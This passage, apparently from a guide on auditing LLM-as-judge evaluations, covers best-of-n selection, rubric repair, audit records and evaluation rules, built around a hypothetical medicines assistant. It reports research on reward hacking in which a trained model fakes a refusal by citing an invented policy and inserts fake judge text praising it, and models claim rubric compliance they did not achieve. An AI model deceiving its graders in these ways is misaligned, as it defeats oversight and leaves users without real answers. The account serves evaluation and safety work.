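Some selection is still better than accepting every rewrite. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model repeatedly rewrote its own answers with no judge to reject the worse versions. The answers grew longer, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. Keeping only the rewrites that a judge preferred gave better results.

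### Choosing among several drafts

Instead of rewriting one draft, an operator can generate several and release the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-*n* selection. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measures how much it helps:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best choices − quality of random choices)

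A judge that always finds the best answer has a recovery of 100%, and one that chooses at random has 0%. On 5,000 requests with four answers each, GPT-5's recovery was only 21.0%, even though its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, a level many teams would consider acceptable. GPT-5 chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between requests. The judge could tell which requests had generally better answers, but an operator has to choose among answers to the same request. Within a request, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of the pairs. If four drafts from the medicines assistant all score 1.0, an operator who picks by score is choosing at random.

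Having GPT-5 compare two answers side by side, instead of scoring each one separately, raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on a different set of pairs. Those pairs included some deliberately poor answers, which made the task easier. In a stricter test with four answers, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring.

A better judge can help considerably. On 500 requests, recovery ranged from 18.6% with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge to 69.4% with GPT-5.2. But these tests mostly compared answers from different models or answers written under different instructions. When all four answers came from one model, as they would in the medicines assistant, recovery was 2.2% in a pilot of only 24 requests. The reference scores are also only a stand-in for quality.

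Generating more drafts also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If four drafts all lack the warning and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one will pass.

### Training a model against a judge

Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure over a much longer period. A model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Its scores then rise more than its answers improve.

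In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned in writing first. They then trained other models to score well with the smaller judges.

Models trained against the judges that scored directly reached almost the maximum score of 9 from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. Giving the small judge a rubric for each question raised its agreement with the reference judge from 0.88 to 0.90 on ordinary answers, but the models trained against it still learned to exploit it. A judge that does well on a fixed test set can therefore still fail once a model is trained against it.

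With the best reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose too. But the researchers read 100 outputs from one of the trained models and found that it had learned to deceive both judges. When asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it refused and claimed that a platform policy banned essays. It then added text that looked like a separate assessment and praised the refusal as correct.

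The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the output of this small Llama model to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the Llama model above Gemini 2.5. A higher score from an independent judge therefore does not prove that the answer improved. The experiment does not show how often this happens, because its judges are old and two other base models did not learn such an effective trick.

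Cruder versions of this problem have appeared in other training experiments. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have met the rubric without giving the requested explanation. A keyword search flagged such claims in 3,082 of 4,096 responses. Some of the flagged responses may have been good, but the judge could give high scores to ones that were not.

Rubrics can also reward a model for saying more. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and others in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to including particular statements. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims. A judge with the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of requests, while judges without the rubric preferred the original's on 78.4%. Such a model can satisfy some safety criteria by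 adding a standard line about consulting a doctor.

In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the evidence could not settle the question, yet an answer that asserted a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest one. This is a single example, but it resembles the case of the generated rubric that favoured an answer with an invented interest rate.

A team that edits the assistant's prompt every week and keeps whichever version scores highest is also selecting for the judge's mistakes, even without training a model.

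### Repairing the rubric

Better wording can close some of these loopholes. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, tested rubrics by attacking them:

1. One model reads a criterion and writes an answer intended to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose.
2. A judge scores the answer from 0 to 10.
3. Another model, which doesn't know the score, decides whether the answer really violates that purpose.

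An attack succeeds if the answer scores at least 7 and the final model confirms the violation. The researchers ran 500 attacks on each criterion, then used the successful ones to rewrite the criteria. The edits included listing things that should earn no credit, capping the score when an answer has a serious fault, and replacing abstract terms with observable ones.

| Rubric | Successful attacks | Agreement between judges (Krippendorff's alpha) |
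|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4% | 0.531 |
| Repaired, with agreement protected | 36.0% | 0.519 |
| Repaired for resistance to attack alone | 29.9% | 0.488 |

The repairs helped, but more than a third of attacks still worked when the researchers protected agreement. These rates are uncertain because people confirmed only 72.7% of the violations the checking model flagged, and a stronger attacker might find more loopholes. The study covered general rubrics derived from people's preferences, not fixed safety requirements.

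The same kind of edit for the medicines assistant would add a sentence to the kidney criterion, such as "Give no credit for advice to take care, or for a claim that all warnings are included". Roy and colleagues found that specific criteria can also give an attacker a clearer target, so the team should test the new wording on deliberately evasive drafts.

### Limits on attempts and a separate final check

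The medicines team should rewrite only drafts that fail, and keep the original in case the rewrite is worse. One rewrite is a reasonable limit until pharmacists have measured how many bad drafts pass at each stage. The limit should cover every new version, including any that the system generates from scratch.

A separate evaluator should then check the version that passes, without seeing the criticism or the first judge's verdict. If this evaluator had the same error rates as the medicines judge and their errors were independent, the share of bad drafts among those that pass after one rewrite would fall from 7.4% to 2.5%. With the same error rates but errors as correlated as those in Kohli's panel of nine judges, the share would fall only to 4.5%. That is still above the 4% cut-off for review, so a rule that looks for the approved warning may be a better final check.

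During training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. The same measure could help monitor the loop in the medicines assistant, where a rising share may mean that the rewriter is learning to satisfy only the first judge. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge can also be wrong.

The final evaluator should judge each answer only once. If answers it fails are rewritten and sent back to it, bad answers get more chances to pass this check too. A draft that fails the final check, or runs out of attempts, should go to a pharmacist or be replaced with the fixed message. If every version of an answer has failed, the operator shouldn't release the highest-scoring one.

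## What must accompany a score before an auditor can rely on it?

Even if the medicines team sets its pass mark sensibly and limits rewrites, an outside auditor may see only the result, such as a pass rate of 92%. The auditor didn't write the rubric or label the calibration set. To rely on that pass rate, the auditor needs an argument connecting it to a claim about released answers, and records good enough to test each step of that argument.

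### A complete argument for the medicines assistant

Suppose the team claims that fewer than 2% of released answers omit a required warning. In September, its judge scored 10,000 first drafts and passed 9,200, and the operator released only those. Given the judge's measured error rates, anywhere from 0.7% to 3.3% of the released answers could have omitted a warning, a range too wide to support the claim. So the team drew 1,500 of the released answers at random. Two pharmacists read each one without seeing any automated verdict, and a third settled their disagreements. They found a required warning missing from 15 answers, or 1.0%.

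| Part of the argument | What the team supplies | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 2% of released answers omit a required warning | What finding would prove the team wrong |
| Scope | September's answers, in English, about 40 medicines, from one version of the assistant | Which users and answers the result covers |
| Score and release rule | The judge passed 9,200 of 10,000 drafts, and the operator released only those | Whether other answers reached users unchecked |
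| Judge configuration | The exact model version, prompt, rubric, settings and threshold | Whether today's judge is the one the team tested |
| Calibration result | Pharmacists found 15 bad answers in a random 1,500, and the judge caught 168 of a separate set of 240 bad drafts | Whether pharmacists would accept what the judge passes |
| Interval | 0.6% to 1.6%, at 95% confidence | Whether the sample can distinguish 1% from 2% |
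| Assumptions | The list of warnings is complete, pharmacists notice omissions, and later questions resemble September's | Which weak points to test first |
| Defeating findings | A changed judge, a new user group, or a type of failure that nobody labelled | When to stop relying on the claim |

An auditor needs the score's confidence interval because one bad answer in a sample of 100 gives a rate of 1.0%, but the true rate could be as high as 5.4%.

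The pharmacists' sample provides most of the evidence. The pass rate only shows how many answers the operator released, and the estimate of 1.0% doesn't use the judge's error rates. The team will need the 240 bad drafts later to show that the judge still catches as many of them as it did in September. Reading 1,500 answers at 150 reviews a week would take ten weeks, and the team may want to change the assistant before then.

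### Findings that would defeat the claim

A weaker judge could make the claim false even if the drafts stayed the same. At the top of the interval, about 151 of the released answers are bad. If the judge catches 70% of bad drafts, there were about 503 bad drafts before screening. A judge that caught only 63% of them would let through about 185, and the share of bad answers among those released would reach 2%.

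A new user group could do the same. Suppose people who write in Polish grow from almost none to 10% of users, and 12% of the answers they receive lack a warning. The overall rate of missing warnings rises to 2.1%, although the English answers are as good as before.

The pharmacists also worked from a list of required warnings. If the list leaves out a pregnancy warning that a leaflet requires, none of the 1,500 labels will show when an answer omits it. If another 1% of answers omit that warning, the true rate is about 2%. The claim also doesn't cover wrong doses, so an auditor shouldn't read "fewer than 2%" as the share of unsafe answers.

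Finally, the pharmacists may overlook some missing warnings. If they notice only two in three, the true rate is about 1.5% and the top of the interval is about 2.5%. The auditor therefore needs to know how often the first two pharmacists agreed, how the third settled the other cases, and what each of them could see while labelling. Published research often omits these details. The Hindustan Times opinion article *Human gold standards are built, not given* cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts. More than half of the papers didn't report whether reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how disagreements were resolved.

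The same article describes an experiment that supports hiding the judge's verdicts from human labellers. Crowdworkers who saw a model's suggested labels worked no faster, but they became more confident and their labels moved towards the suggestions. The model's measured performance rose when the researchers tested it against these workers' labels.

### Records that let someone else reproduce the score

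An auditor may want to recompute the score from saved verdicts or run the judge again, and each requires different records. To recompute the 92%, the auditor needs the judge's reply for each draft, the program that parsed the replies, and the rule for combining verdicts. To run the judge again, the auditor needs the drafts, the leaflets as they stood in September, the complete judge configuration, and a provider that still offers the model.

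*Best Practice*, a guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published for outside evaluators in July 2026, covers most of these records. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to keep the full logs of both the tested model and the judge, the model version, the provider, the prompts and settings, and the exact version of the evaluation code. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different settings, which may change its performance.

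An auditor also needs a record of failed and unreadable replies from the judge. Yang and colleagues found that structured debate between judges could change many decisions. But they argue that, without logs of how the software read each reply and what it did when it couldn't read one, nobody can tell whether the debate caused the change. If the medicines judge crashed on 300 drafts and the operator's software counted them as passes, the 92% would include 300 drafts that no judge had assessed.

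The team should also record which configurations it tried and rejected, and which labelled drafts it used to make the choice. The Network tells evaluators to use one set of items to adjust the prompts for the model under test and to report results from another set. Arawjo recommends much the same for a judge's prompt. As a rough starting point, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustment and the rest for the final test.

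Even a detailed record can leave it unclear which model gave a score. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) compared 11 configurations of models that draft legal reports. The paper's text says a single GPT judge scored all 11, including three GPT configurations, but its table lists Anthropic's Opus as the judge for those three. Either a GPT model scored other GPT models, or different judges scored the two model families and a difference between the families' scores may reflect the judges. The saved replies, each labeled with the judge's name, would show which model scored each configuration.

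### What current guidance asks of automated grading

Two sets of "cards" give teams a standard form for these records. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, criteria, trial stage, final judge and assessment of the judge's scores. Some questions go beyond technical settings. Question 17 is about what the criteria miss, which would give the medicines team a reason to look for the absent pregnancy warning, and Question 45 is about the harm that could result from acting on the scores.

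Komarla and Szymanski's MERCI card is closer to a release record. A team completes one for each round of testing, including rounds that end without a release. It records the judge's scores, the human scores and the gap between them for each criterion, along with the release decision and the minimum scores for release.

Google has also published a method for auditing LLM judges. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that it involves repeating the scoring to test stability, comparing verdicts with experts' using a measure that corrects for chance, and using several judges.

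| Source | Comparison with people | Repeatability | Choice of judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Validate the judge on a representative sample | Run several trials per test item | Consider several judges or rubrics |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | Report how the team evaluated the judge and tested its validity | Report any reliability tests | Report the model's family, version and date of access, and justify the choice |
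| Komarla and Szymanski | If people also score, report the gap for each criterion | Score each output several times and report the spread | Use a different family from the writer's, or record the exception |
| Google, as reported by Lagonsin | Use chance-corrected agreement with experts | Score the same output repeatedly | Give each criterion its own judge, and run at least two models |

All four sources treat human judgement as the main check on an automated judge, and none treats the judge's good record elsewhere as sufficient. The Network calls for a "representative sample" and Google for chance-corrected agreement (kappa), but a representative sample may contain too few bad drafts to estimate kappa precisely. The medicines team therefore needs its 240 bad drafts as well as the random 1,500.

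The sources differ most on what to do with a result. The Network leaves the interpretation of results outside its guide, and Chehbouni and colleagues say that "good enough" depends on the task. Komarla and Szymanski, however, give a release rule that requires a minimum score on each criterion as well as a minimum average. The team chooses these minimums and should do so before seeing the scores.

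Google's third part needs the most caution. According to Lagonsin, Google says that agreement between models can help teams spot deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. Comparing the judges can reveal one that has drifted from the others but not mistakes they all share, and the earlier panel of nine judges was worth only about two independent votes.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) comes closest to a template for the argument itself. It proposes that a reader should be able to trace each possible failure to a test, each test to saved material, and each measure to evidence that it works. It also proposes a minimum of about 100 test examples for an early system, and more for riskier ones. For the medicines claim, 100 would be far too few, because even if none of those answers were bad, the true rate of bad answers could still be about 3%.

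### A card that recorded no release

Komarla and Szymanski's example shows why an auditor should examine more than the average score. Komarla founded Redo.io, a nonprofit that produces statistical reports for people who challenge their sentences under California's Racial Justice Act. Ordinary software calculates the racial disparities, and a language model explains them. A lawyer must review each report before filing it.

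A GPT judge scored 30 reports 15 times each on nine criteria, and three experts scored them independently. The overall averages were close, at 0.92 from the judge and 0.88 from the experts, partly because differences on individual criteria cancelled out. On three criteria about sample size, the judge gave the maximum of 1.00 and the experts averaged 0.80. On the criterion about limitations in the data, the judge gave 0.75 and the experts 0.96.

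The experts' scores weren't a sound standard either, because their agreement was hardly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08). Komarla and Szymanski took this to mean that the rubric was ambiguous, and the team ran another round instead of releasing the system. They also disclosed that they had set no minimum scores in advance. An auditor who saw only 0.92 and 0.88 would not have known any of this.

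The card records that scores rose by 0.21 between rounds, but it can't show whether a new model, a revised prompt or extra background material caused the rise. Komarla and Szymanski also acknowledge that lawyers without technical training couldn't readily use the card to decide whether the system is ready. A hospital that wants to buy the medicines assistant would have the same difficulty, so it would need the claim and its exceptions in ordinary language, with the card as supporting evidence.

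### The NIST draft and its critics

NIST, the US standards institute, has written a broader guide to automated testing, called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as an initial public draft of voluntary practices, released in January 2026. The draft covers how to define a test's purpose, run the test, and analyse and report the results. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and the Network's July guide still links to the draft.

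NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments, but some organisations have published their own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's structure and its advice to qualify claims, but the researchers object that the draft focuses on capability and treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated trials to be a basic requirement. Their evidence comes from more than 500 test runs of 14 models that used tools to complete tasks.

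One of their reasons applies to the 15 bad answers. If the assistant always omits the warning for the same two medicines, the operator can send questions about those medicines to a pharmacist, which wouldn't work if the omissions were unpredictable, even at the same 1.0% rate. The researchers also want reports to show how severe the failures are. Fifteen missing warnings about drowsiness and 15 about kidney disease would produce the same rate but could cause very different amounts of harm.

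The Princeton researchers found that grading errors can also distort other measurements. In a customer-service test, some answer keys were wrong, so a model that confidently gave the right answer appeared overconfident. When they used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the models seemed better at predicting their own failures. An auditor who checks the assistant's confidence scores should therefore check the labels first.

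The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race. Its automated scoring missed invented content and faults in the prompt templates, which people found by reading the raw data. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA and 17 other organisations ask NIST to recommend human review, monitoring after launch, and separate results for legally protected groups in areas such as housing and healthcare.

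Separate results for different groups of users could change how an auditor views the medicines claim. Suppose 60 of the 1,500 sampled answers went to people who mentioned kidney disease, and six of the 15 bad answers were among them. The rate of bad answers would be 10% for those users, compared with about 0.6% for everyone else. The overall claim would still be true, but the assistant would be failing most often with the people who most need the warning.

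### When the developer's own model grades the answers

A developer that grades its assistant with its own model has an interest in a high score, and the judge may also favour answers from its own model family, as earlier tests of self-preference showed. A judge from another company helps with the second problem. Komarla and Szymanski recommend a judge that comes from a different model family and reasons at least as thoroughly as the model that wrote the answers. They allow exceptions for cost or availability if the team records them and considers their effect on the scores.

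A judge from a different model family can still be wrong. In the Redo.io test, such a judge gave much higher marks than the experts on sample size. For the medicines assistant, blind human labels on the developer's own outputs are better evidence than high scores from a second model. The auditor should also draw the random sample, or at least verify how the team drew it, because a developer that picks the 1,500 answers can leave out the worst ones.

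Outside auditors can have conflicts of interest too. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. When companies use outside evaluators, they usually pay them and control their access. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, who said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

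In the same report, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the current arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The report also describes a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers and evaluators, calling for evaluators to control what they publish, disclose conflicts, and receive the same access as a company's own safety staff. For the medicines assistant, that access would include failed drafts and judge logs as well as a summary of the results.

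### The legal position

California's governor signed two laws on AI evaluators in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a register of evaluators. In November, an expert group is due to recommend whether companies that develop the most powerful systems must have embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. California has therefore legislated on who audits AI before deciding how much evidence an audit needs. In Congress, the proposed Frontier Act would add federal testing requirements.

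According to the Network, the safety and security chapter of Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means test results hold under real conditions. Because the code concerns general-purpose models, it is more relevant to the company that supplies the assistant's underlying model than to the medicines team.

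Two other sets of duties start later, those for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act in December 2027 and those for audits in Illinois in 2028. A team that falls under any of these laws should check whether the law's text and any technical standards accept a model judge's score before building its evidence around one.

A legal duty to audit doesn't guarantee a careful audit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues recently wrote evaluation guidelines for policymakers. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they concluded that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they assess a system only to satisfy the law. For example, an organisation might satisfy a rule requiring "human validation" with six human labels or with 1,500.

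### When the team has to test again

The September result covers one assistant, one judge and one month's users. AGO's rules cancel a judge's validation when its model, rubric or threshold changes, and the medicines argument needs a wider set of triggers:

| Trigger | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model, prompt, settings or threshold | Both of the judge's error rates | Rescore the 240 bad drafts and a set of acceptable ones |
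| New model or prompt for the assistant | How often drafts omit warnings, and how they word them | Label a new random sample of released answers |
| New leaflet or rubric | Which warnings count as required | Update the criteria and relabel the affected drafts |
| New language or user group | The questions and the share of bad answers | Label a separate sample from that group |
| A complaint about a failure that nobody labelled | Whether the claim covers the harm | Search past answers, then add a criterion and labels |
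| Different scores on unchanged drafts | Possibly the provider's model | Treat it as a new judge |

This list should include small edits to the assistant's prompt. When Commey added general rules to the prompt of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that was answering questions from supplied documents, the number of answers that met the content and citation requirements fell from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30. The test was small, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance. Stronger instructions about output format helped the same model extract data, so a team can't assume that an edit that helps with one task won't hurt performance on another.

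The last trigger requires regular checks, because the team may not know that anything has changed. Scale AI's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* reports that results from the same judged test changed by as much as 10% to 15% from one day to the next. A team that compares Monday's version with Tuesday's could mistake such a change for an improvement. The team can guard against this by scoring both versions on the same day, alongside a fixed set of drafts.

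That fixed set can include the 240 bad drafts, of which the judge caught 168 (70%) in September. If it catches only about 152 (63%), the claim has no margin left at the top of the interval. The team should set its alarm above 152, because 240 drafts give only an approximate measure of the judge's performance.

A provider may also withdraw the judge. NFHA faced this risk in its housing tests and recommends written procedures for replacing a judge. The medicines team should choose a replacement in advance and score the fixed set with both judges while the old one is still available. If the old judge is withdrawn first, the team can still compare the replacement's verdicts with the saved ones on the fixed set, but it can't score new drafts with the old judge.

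Until the new tests are complete, the team can keep using the old configuration if it still works. Otherwise, it can have pharmacists review the drafts that pass, or use the fixed message where there are too many to review. The team can keep the claim in the records as a statement about September, with the date of the change beside it.
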